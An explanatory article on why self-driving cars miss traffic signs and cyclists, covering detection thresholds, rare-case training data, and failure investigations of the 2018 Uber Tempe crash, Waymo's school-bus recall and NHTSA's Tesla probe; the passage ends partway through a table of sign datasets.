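# Why Self-Driving Vehicles Miss Traffic Signs and Cyclists, and How Training Data and Safety Cases Address Rare Failures

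## How a driving system recognises a sign or a cyclist

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle in place of a person. To identify other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, lane markings, traffic lights and signs, the software uses models that engineers train on recorded examples. These models recognise common objects well in ordinary conditions. They fail most often on things the recordings seldom contain, such as a stop sign behind a branch or a cyclist on an unusual bicycle at night.

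How much a failure matters depends partly on who is supposed to notice it. The usual classification, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It groups levels 1 and 2 as driver support and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS). With level 2 driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible. Despite its name, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* is at this level. The company's product page states that the features need active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. An ADS performs the whole driving task within set limits without supervision, though at level 3 a person must still take over on request. Waymo's driverless taxis, at level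 4, do not need the passenger to take over. An attentive driver can still brake if driver assistance misses a stop sign, but an ADS has only its own safeguards.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of roads, weather, light, speeds and places in which its designers intend it to drive. An ODD might be the streets of one city, below 40 miles an hour, in any weather except snow. The ODD also affects what kind of fault a miss is. Failing to recognise a snow-covered sign is a gap in the system's ability if the ODD includes snow, but if it doesn't, the fault is that the car was driving in those conditions.

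### From sensor to brakes

Suppose an ADS is driving a car towards a junction with a stop sign, and a cyclist is riding ahead near the kerb. Waymo has published enough about its system to show how it would process the sign and the cyclist.

Before Waymo starts service in a new area, it maps the area in detail, including lane markers, kerbs and stop signs. The car matches live sensor data against this map to work out its own position, and the map shows where permanent stop signs are before the car's cameras detect them. The map also includes signs that face other road users. For example, it can show that a vehicle on the cross street has a stop sign, so the system can respond quickly if that vehicle is going too fast to stop (Waymo, 2020). A new temporary sign is not on the map, so the car has to recognise it from live sensor data.

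Cameras capture colour and lettering, so the system uses them to read signs. Waymo (2020) claimed that its long-range cameras identify stop signs more than 500 metres away. Lidar measures shape and position in three dimensions by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works in rain, fog and snow. The system can also check one sensor against another. When a camera detects what looks like a stop sign, lidar can help show whether it is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021). Lidar also adds an accurate distance to the part of the camera image that shows a cyclist, which Waymo (2026) considers critical near vulnerable road users.

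Software then looks for objects in this data (detection), gives each one a type (classification) and attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It discards objects that score below a fixed value, the confidence threshold. Next, tracking links detections in successive video frames into one object with a history. The track supplies the cyclist's speed and direction, and the system can use it to keep following her for a few frames while a parked van hides her. Many trackers wait for several matching detections before they accept a new object, which filters out brief false detections but adds a delay of a fraction of a second.

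Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. Suppose the cyclist is riding at 5 metres a second and a parked van blocks her path 15 metres ahead. The system might estimate a 70% chance that she swings out round the van in about three seconds and a 30% chance that she stops behind it (these numbers are invented). Cyclists and cars move differently, so if the system detects her but classifies her wrongly, its forecast can be wrong too. Planning then compares possible paths for the car against both possibilities and picks one, in this case slowing down to stay behind her, and the controls carry it out.

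A driving system doesn't have to predict how a stop sign will move, but it must recognise the sign early enough to stop. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the software reacts. If the system first recognises the sign at 15 metres, that counts as a miss, even if it does so with high confidence.

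### Inside the detector

A detector must find an object before a classifier can identify it. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines two widely used detectors to see where they miss objects. Both detectors first turn the pixels into numerical features and propose rectangular regions that might contain something. They adjust each rectangle to fit, score it against every class they know and against "background", and drop the ones below the threshold. Finally, they remove duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes. The detectors can miss an object at any of these steps. For example, if no region covers the object, the classifier never receives the features it needs to identify it.

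On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the two detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of the objects. The classifier caused between 77.5% and 94% of these misses, most often by scoring a proposed region that contained the object as background. When a robot's camera saw household objects from odd angles, the main error was confusion between classes. In pictures from robots underground, background errors made up at least 82.8% of the misses. These percentages do not apply to cars, because none of the images are of driving and newer detectors arrange the steps differently. The sequence of steps is still useful for working out why a detector missed a sign, because the miss could come from several different faults with different remedies.

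### Where the stages blur

The chain above describes a modular system, in which perception, prediction and planning are separate programs. Many developers have moved towards end-to-end training, which uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part of the network, including the part that processes images. In his October 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described one large network that takes in camera pixels and outputs the next driving action, with no explicit step that detects vehicles. He argued that the hand-over between perception and planning loses information. A modular detector that passes on only detections above its threshold does discard the weak evidence in a lower score, such as 0.4.

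The label "end-to-end" covers very different designs, though. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded, since many such systems keep structured intermediate results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system, a model trained end to end that still produces objects, their attributes and road elements along the way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying in an interview, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo also tried pure end-to-end systems and concluded that they fell short of its safety bar. Both companies are defending their own product, and their statements do not show which design misses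 fewer cyclists.

If a system keeps a list of objects, engineers investigating a failure can check whether the cyclist was on it. Elluswamy says that Tesla's network can also output objects and traffic signs on request, which helps with debugging, but he calls these outputs auxiliary to the control actions. A cyclist may appear in these outputs yet have had little influence on the steering.

### Learning from examples

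Whatever its design, the model learns from data. In the simplest case, people draw a box around every sign and cyclist in a large set of images and label each box. The model predicts the boxes and labels, a program measures how far the predictions are from the human ones, and the training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model usually does well on new images that resemble the training images.

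A model can do badly on rare kinds of object for two reasons. First, training reduces the total error across all examples, and errors on a kind of object that makes up one example in 100,000 add almost nothing to that total. Second, a handful of examples is too few to show which features matter. If every night-time cyclist in the data wears a reflective vest, the model may learn to recognise the vest instead of the cyclist.

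*Delving into the Pre-training Paradigm of Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested a single-camera detector on all eight object classes in KITTI, an early driving dataset, and found that detection scores were lower for classes with fewer training examples. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) retrained detectors on all the classes in nuScenes, another driving dataset, whose official benchmark scores only the common ones. The detectors' average precision, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and is usually given out of 100, was 0.1 for children and 0.1 for strollers. Counting examples per class does not reveal every gap. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) points to vehicles with irregular shapes, which share a label with thousands of ordinary ones but which even the best detectors have trouble detecting.

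Detectors do not always miss more objects in rare conditions. Miller and colleagues also ran their COCO-trained detectors on low-light photographs and found miss rates of 28.4% and 30.3%, no worse than on COCO. The comparison is loose because the photographs came from websites and showed only twelve classes of familiar object, but it is a reason to measure performance in the dark before assuming it is bad.

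### What the threshold trades

The detection rate is the share of real objects that the system detects. Machine-learning papers call it recall, but in the car industry a recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect. A false alarm is a detection of an object that isn't there. The counts below come from a hypothetical test with 1,000 real stop signs.

| Confidence threshold | Signs detected | Signs missed | Detection rate | False alarms | Share of detections that are real |
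|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 990 | 10 | 99% | 400 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 960 | 40 | 96% | 60 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 880 | 120 | 88% | 5 | 99% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 detects 110 more signs but adds 395 false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a stop sign on a bus advertisement may cause a crash behind it, so developers cannot just choose the lowest setting. They can set different thresholds for different classes and accept more false alarms for cyclists than for parking signs. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the matching false-alarm figure, because almost any detector can reach a high rate by reporting too much. Lowering the threshold also helps only with objects that get some score. The ten signs still missed at 0.2 may score close to zero, in which case no usable threshold would detect them.

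### Frames and encounters

These counts include only one chance to recognise each sign, but a moving car gets many. An encounter is one whole approach to a sign or road user, and it contains many video frames. *WOD-E2E*, by Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), provides driving video at ten frames a second, so 20 frames last two seconds.

Suppose the system misses the sign in any one frame with probability 0.1, independently of the other frames. The probability of missing it in all 20 frames is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is so small that no fleet would ever encounter such a miss. Even a tracker that requires three detections before it accepts the sign would fail only about 1.6 times in 10¹⁶ encounters. On this reasoning, a detector that misses the sign in a tenth of frames is more than good enough.

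If snow covers the sign, the system misses it in all 20 frames for the same reason, so 20 frames give it no better chance of recognising the sign than one.

Suppose this happens in one encounter out of 10,000. The miss rate per frame rises only from 10% to 10.009%. The miss rate per encounter rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in every 10,000 approaches, and practically all of those signs are snow-covered. Safety depends on shared causes like this one, which a frame-by-frame test score barely reflects. Halving the ordinary frame error would greatly improve the score but leave the number of missed signs practically unchanged.

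Real driving lies between the two cases. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture, so their errors are never fully independent, but a low sun may spoil the images for only half of an approach. Other kinds of sensor, and a map that already includes the sign, help to the extent that the same conditions do not make them fail too.

### The long tail

Snow on a sign is one of many situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. Engineers call these situations the long tail. To estimate its size, Xu and colleagues ran an automatic search over 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult situations, including construction zones, debris, and interactions with cyclists and pedestrians. The search returned 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or some 2,000 miles, which is 0.03% of the total. At that rate, the 200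 million miles in the title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) would include about 60,000 miles of such situations.

The figure depends heavily on how the long tail is defined. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of difficult scenes, also counts as long tail whatever falls outside the most frequent 80% of nuScenes. Because 88% of the reference scenes are in daylight, all night driving qualifies. This definition covers about one scene in eight, while the other covers about one mile in 3,300. A developer who says a dataset covers the long tail could be using either definition.

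## How to trace a failure to its cause in recorded incidents

A self-driving car may hit a cyclist because it failed to detect her, because it detected her but predicted her path badly, or because it predicted her path well but braked too late. News reports often call it a perception failure when a car hits a cyclist or runs a stop sign, but the fault may lie in prediction or braking. The three faults need different remedies, so an investigator has to find out which one occurred before anyone collects more training data.

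### The order of questions

The questions follow the chain from sensors to brakes, and end with the people who supervise or advise the system.

| Question | Records that answer it | Usual remedy for a fault here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the object in view of a working sensor? | Raw camera, lidar and radar recordings | Other sensors, lower speed or a narrower ODD |
| 2. Did the system detect it? | Detections, including those below the confidence threshold | More training examples or a different threshold |
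| 3. Did it assign the right class? | Class and score at each moment | More examples of the classes it confused |
| 4. Did it keep one continuous track? | Track number and past positions | New tracking rules |
| 5. Did it predict the movement correctly? | Forecast paths and their probabilities | More recordings of such movement, or different assumptions |
| 6. Did it plan the right response and carry it out? | Planned path, brake and steering commands | New planning rules or braking limits |
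| 7. Did a person fail to step in, or give the system a wrong answer? | Cabin video, driver inputs, messages to remote staff | Better alerts, training, staffing or screens |

An investigator should record a time for each answer, because a detection that comes too late is also a miss. The investigator should also go through all seven questions even after finding a fault, because several stages may have failed and the earliest failure is not always the one that determined the outcome. For each stage, the investigator should ask whether the car would have stopped in time if that stage had worked and nothing else had changed. Engineers can often check this by replaying the recorded sensor data through corrected software.

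The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asks for much the same information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) is a letter to Tesla about traffic violations by cars using Tesla's driver assistance. For every crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was correct, and whether it conflicted with map data. It must also include the planned driving response, the warnings to the driver, and the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel.

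It also matters who wrote a record. An owner's complaint is an allegation, usually by someone who saw the road and the vehicle's screen but can't see the software's logs. A recall report is a manufacturer's explanation of a fault in its own product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, examines the evidence itself and publishes a probable cause, although it may later revise the facts in its preliminary reports.

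### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this record of the last seconds:

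| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
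| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her no longer possible; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

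The sensors were working, and two of them detected the woman in good time. In the forward camera's recording, however, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. An investigator with only that video might have concluded that the car could not have detected her earlier.

Detection also worked, and the system kept detecting her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and each change of class made its prediction of her path less reliable. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, but whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds before the crash, it reclassified the woman as a vehicle and, with no past positions to use, predicted that she would stay still. By 3.9 seconds it had a short history again, but it assumed that vehicles follow their lane, so it predicted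 that she would travel along the left lane. Then the class changed again. She was walking steadily across the road, but the system never used enough of her positions in a row to predict that.

Even if the software had labeled the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted her crossing in time. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not consider jaywalkers. The software could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

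The sixth question reveals a separate fault. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash needed more than that, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

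A rough calculation from the logged speeds helps separate these faults. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, a distance it covered in about two seconds at its travelling speed. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left enough time to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the woman was about 22 metres away. Removing the one-second delay but keeping the braking limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. The braking limits therefore mattered more than the delay at that point, though neither would have mattered if the earlier forecast had been correct.

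The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route. Someone looking only at the speed log might wrongly think that it had reacted to the woman.

The operator was looking down from about six seconds to about one second before impact. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The NTSB was judging the whole test operation, in which the operator was the main safeguard, so its finding of a human probable cause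 does not clear the software.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking active. The car avoided a collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results show the best the braking could do.

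Training on more images of people pushing bicycles at night might have helped the software label the woman correctly and consistently, but it would not have changed the rule that discarded her past positions or the limits on braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is a company's claim about an encounter its engineers already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian. Driving more miles on the same roads would not necessarily have exposed the problem, since Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

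### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side, is extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the car passed close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

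Waymo notified the regulator, NHTSA, of a safety recall covering 3,067 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It reported that its cars were stopping or had already stopped for school buses, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo did not attribute the problem to a failure to recognise the stop arm.

Waymo traced the failure to two parts of the software: a long-standing feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, introduced in the software release of 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

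On this account, the first three questions all have good answers, and the fault lies in prediction and planning. More pictures of school buses would not help, because the car had already stopped for the bus. The remedy was an update that gives staying still for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of another vehicle's way, even if the system still wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus. Engineers could still use recorded school-bus encounters as a test, running each new release on them to check whether the car stays stopped. The fault appeared when an earlier update changed how an existing feature behaved, and a check of the new prediction method alone might not reveal such a change.

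According to the chronology in Waymo's report to NHTSA, the first event the company linked to the fault took place on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed the update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour.

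#### Does the explanation cover every incident?

The published counts come from different organisations and overlap, so they cannot be added up. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025, to the fault. The Austin school district listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The district said five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would fix the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December.

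Atlanta's public schools reported six more cases between May and 11 November (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it. Waymo's chronology also mentions "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some were already doing so before the release. Waymo may have found a real fault that explains only some of the incidents.

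An incident on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update, had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it from investigation HWY26FH007. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students in clear daylight. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally during the same stop.

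The immediate error here was human, but the investigation should go further. The car's question suggests that the software was unsure whether the signals were active. Training on more images of flashing lights and stop arms might make such questions rarer, but it would not stop an agent from answering them wrongly. The investigator needs to know what the agent could see, how old the picture was and how quickly the agent had to reply. The car also moved off on one person's answer while the stop arms were still out, and Waymo could require it to wait for a second opinion or for the bus to leave. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent answered "No".

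#### The query into the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the update that served as the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency closed its original evaluation in favour of the query, numbered RQ26006, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that the total number of incidents is not public.

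If most incidents happened after the update, the update did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. As an invented example, suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Then 60% of the incidents happened after the update, even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. To calculate the real rates, NHTSA would need the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses that Waymo's cars met.

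Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. This is encouraging, but citations undercount incidents because someone has to record the car and issue the citation. The first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one. In December 2025, the company had told KSAT that it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Even if that was true on average, it does not explain the later incidents.

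An operator can reduce the risk before it knows the cause by keeping its cars out of situations where they have failed. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students get on and off buses, and told CBS News that the company refused. Waymo did limit freeway driving in 2026 while it looked for the root causes of its cars' trouble with freeway construction zones. It told NHTSA in its recall report that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. More training images might help the cars recognise the zones, but correcting the priorities would require a change in planning.

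### Tesla at red lights and lane markings

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's driver assistance, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and describes two main kinds of incident, in which cars enter an intersection against a red light or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA is also looking at cars that go straight from turn-only lanes or turn from lanes meant for going straight. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes a separate NHTSA investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust.

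The opening document gives these counts:

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or trying to enter lanes or roads in the wrong direction | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Using the wrong lane at an intersection | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The manufacturer submits the crash reports because a standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. Some complaints describe more than one kind of failure, so the rows overlap. By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its request for information, the totals had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

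These figures do not establish that the system has a defect. They also don't give a rate per mile, because they don't include how far people drove with the system on. NHTSA asked Tesla to provide that mileage by 19 January 2026. The agency does not appear to have closed PE25012, a preliminary evaluation, or upgraded it since then.

The red-light complaints are hard to attribute to one stage because they combine different failures. In some, the car did not stay stopped until the light changed. In others, it did not stop fully, or the screen showed the wrong colour. A wrong colour on the screen suggests a perception error. A car that stops at a red light and then sets off may have misread the light after stopping, applied another lane's green light to itself, or identified the red light correctly but planned the wrong response. NHTSA noted that in at least some of the crashes, the car had stopped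 completely before entering the intersection.

NHTSA learned from Maryland's police and transport authority that several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, which suggests that the failure may be repeatable. A repeatable failure is much easier to investigate because engineers can drive the same approach at different hours and with different software versions, and see what changes the result. The position of the signals or an error in the map could make a car fail repeatedly at one intersection. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but it does not describe the action. If Tesla corrected a local map, the same weakness could remain at every similar intersection. If it retrained the model on that signal layout, that might also help at similar intersections, which engineers could test at intersections they had left out of the training data.

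Tesla's system requires a person to supervise it, so NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. A driver who sees the car waiting at a red light has little reason to expect it to start moving before the light changes. Better training data might make such errors rarer, and an earlier warning would help the driver stop the car when they happen.

The third and sixth questions are harder to separate in Tesla's system, because the network's list of objects and signs is, according to the company's head of AI, auxiliary to the driving. Even if a log shows that the system labelled the light red, engineers therefore can't tell from that alone why the car drove on. They would have to test the network directly, for example by replaying the recording with only the colour of the light changed. If the planned action stays the same, the network was relying on something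 else in the scene, such as the movement of the car in the next lane. To correct that, the training data would need scenes in which the neighbouring car moves off but the correct action is to stay put. More pictures of red lights alone might not be enough.

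## Why stop signs and other traffic signs are missed

Cameras can miss traffic signs because the signs are small, stand at the edge of the road where trees and trucks can hide them, and are readable from a passing car for only a few seconds. Their design should otherwise make them easy to detect. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes them as rigid, flat, limited to a few colours and shapes, and designed to stand out.

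### Distance

The number of pixels a sign fills depends on the camera. *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) used street panoramas, each 8,192 pixels wide, from the Chinese company Tencent. If a panorama covers the full 360 degrees, each degree gets about 23 pixels. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide then spans 1.43 degrees, or about 33 pixels, at 30 metres and 0.43 degrees, or about 10 pixels, at 100 metres.

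At 50 kilometres an hour, with a stopping distance of 24 metres, a car that first recognises the sign at 30 metres has less than half a second to start braking. At 100 kilometres an hour, braking equally hard, it needs about 96 metres to stop, so it would have to recognise the sign when it is about 10 pixels wide in the image. A camera with a narrower view helps, but it covers only a narrow strip of the scene. A hypothetical camera that spreads 3,840 pixels over 30 degrees would show the sign 55 pixels wide at 100 metres.

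Small signs are much harder for some detectors than for others. On the Tencent images, Fast R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, found and correctly classified 24% of signs up to 32 pixels in size, 74% of those between 32 and 96 pixels, and 86% of larger ones. Zhu and colleagues built a network for small objects that reached 87%, 94% and 88% on the same images, so most of the small signs that Fast R-CNN missed contained enough information to be identified. Fast R-CNN examines only regions that a separate program proposes, and the three programs Zhu and colleagues tested covered fewer than 70% of the signs on average, even with 10,000 proposals per image.

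Developers often shrink images to save computing time, which leaves fewer pixels for each sign. Ertler and colleagues ran one detector on images up to 4,000 pixels long and measured an average precision of 73 for signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 94 for signs larger than 96 by 96. When they limited the images to 2,048 pixels, the score for small signs fell to 52, while the score for large signs rose slightly. An investigator should therefore check the resolution of the images that reached the detector, which may be much lower than that of the camera's recording.

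### Trucks, leaves, snow and fading

A truck can hide a sign until it is too late to stop. Suppose a car follows a truck that is 2.5 metres wide, and a stop sign stands 3 metres to the right of the lane's centre. If the car is 20 metres behind the truck, the sign comes into view when it is 48 metres away. If the gap is 10 metres, this distance falls to 24 metres, and a car doing 50 kilometres an hour can no longer stop in time. The car has to leave a larger gap or get the sign's location from a map, because more training data can't make a hidden sign visible.

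Leaves right in front of a sign can hide it for the car's whole approach, while a branch closer to the car hides it for only part of the approach. Leaves also change with the season, so a sign that was clear in recordings from March may be hidden in June.

Even people often cannot identify a sign from a single picture. The annotators of the Mapillary dataset marked 85,122 of 257,543 signs (33%) as ambiguous because they were too small, too badly photographed or too heavily covered to classify. The figure does not separate these causes. The people who labelled the Tencent images could often identify a blurred or partly hidden sign by looking at the previous and next shots.

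Snow can cover a sign's colour and lettering but usually leaves its outline. Fading removes the colour first. A person can still recognise a white octagon as a stop sign, but a model may not if it relies heavily on red.

A competition on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of cropped sign images, provides some evidence of this reliance on colour. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that the winning entry, a committee of neural networks, made about 68 errors on 12,630 test images. One physical sign, a yellow diamond that gives drivers right of way, caused more than 15% of those errors. The committee failed on images of this sign that were so overexposed that the yellow had mostly disappeared. People generally have no trouble with the sign because its shape is unique. The networks apparently depended on colour more than people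 do, though one sign is not enough to estimate how often faded or snowy signs cause misses.

### Glare, night and motion blur

Direct sunlight can overexpose a sign, as it may have done to the yellow diamond. When the sun is behind the sign, the camera shortens its exposure and the face of the sign looks dark. At night the camera needs a longer exposure for the dark scene, but the sign reflects the car's headlights and may be too bright. All of GTSRB's video comes from daytime driving, so a GTSRB score doesn't measure how well a system recognizes signs at night.

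Longer exposures cause motion blur, mostly on nearby signs. At the Tencent resolution, with the car doing 50 kilometres an hour, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second blurs a sign 3 metres to the side by about 2 pixels when it is 30 metres ahead and by about 17 pixels when it is 10 metres ahead.

Stallkamp and colleagues similarly found that computer classifiers did worst on the smallest images but also lost accuracy on the largest ones, which show signs close to the car. People kept improving as the images got larger. For a stop sign, blur in the last few metres matters little if earlier frames were clear, but a lot if a truck hid the sign until then.

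### Signs in unusual places

Most stop signs in driving data are on poles beside junctions. A detector can learn this pattern along with the sign's appearance, and the pattern helps it recognize signs that are unclear.

A detector may miss a stop sign in a place where the training data rarely shows one, such as in the hand of a road worker standing in a lane, on a gate, or on the swing-out arm of a school bus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blurred red patch is four times as likely to appear when there is a stop sign as when there is not. At the corner of a junction, half of the candidate patches in the training data are stop signs, so the chance that this one is a stop sign is 80%. In the middle of a lane at chest height, only one candidate in 100 is a stop sign, so the chance is about 4%. A detector does not do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes its scores in the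 same direction, so the road worker's sign may score below the detection threshold.

A billboard that pictures a stop sign creates the opposite problem. The picture can look exactly like a real sign, so only its surroundings show that drivers need not obey it. Ertler and colleagues list advertisements, banners and billboards among the objects that detectors easily confuse with signs, and their annotators gave a separate label to lookalikes such as car stickers and reflections. Training a detector to ignore context would help it recognise signs held by workers but make it worse at rejecting billboards.

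Zhu and colleagues ran their detector on 90,000 images without traffic signs and reported no false alarms. But few of those images are likely to have shown a lifelike stop sign on a billboard, so false-alarm tests on ordinary streets like this one don't establish whether a detector would mistake such a picture for a real sign. To find out whether context caused a particular miss, engineers can paste the same sign into several backgrounds and compare the detector's scores.

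### Which signs the datasets contain

Three public datasets appear in much of the research on sign recognition.

| Dataset | Where | Size | Classes | How uneven it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 cropped images of more than 1,700 physical signs | 43 | A third of the signs are speed limits |
| Tsinghua-Tencent 100K | Five Chinese cities | 100,000 images, of which 10,000 contain signs | 221 | Only 45 classes have more than 100 examples |
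| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset | Worldwide | 52,453 fully labelled images with 257,543 signs | 313 | Only 32% of the signs belong to one of the 313 classes |

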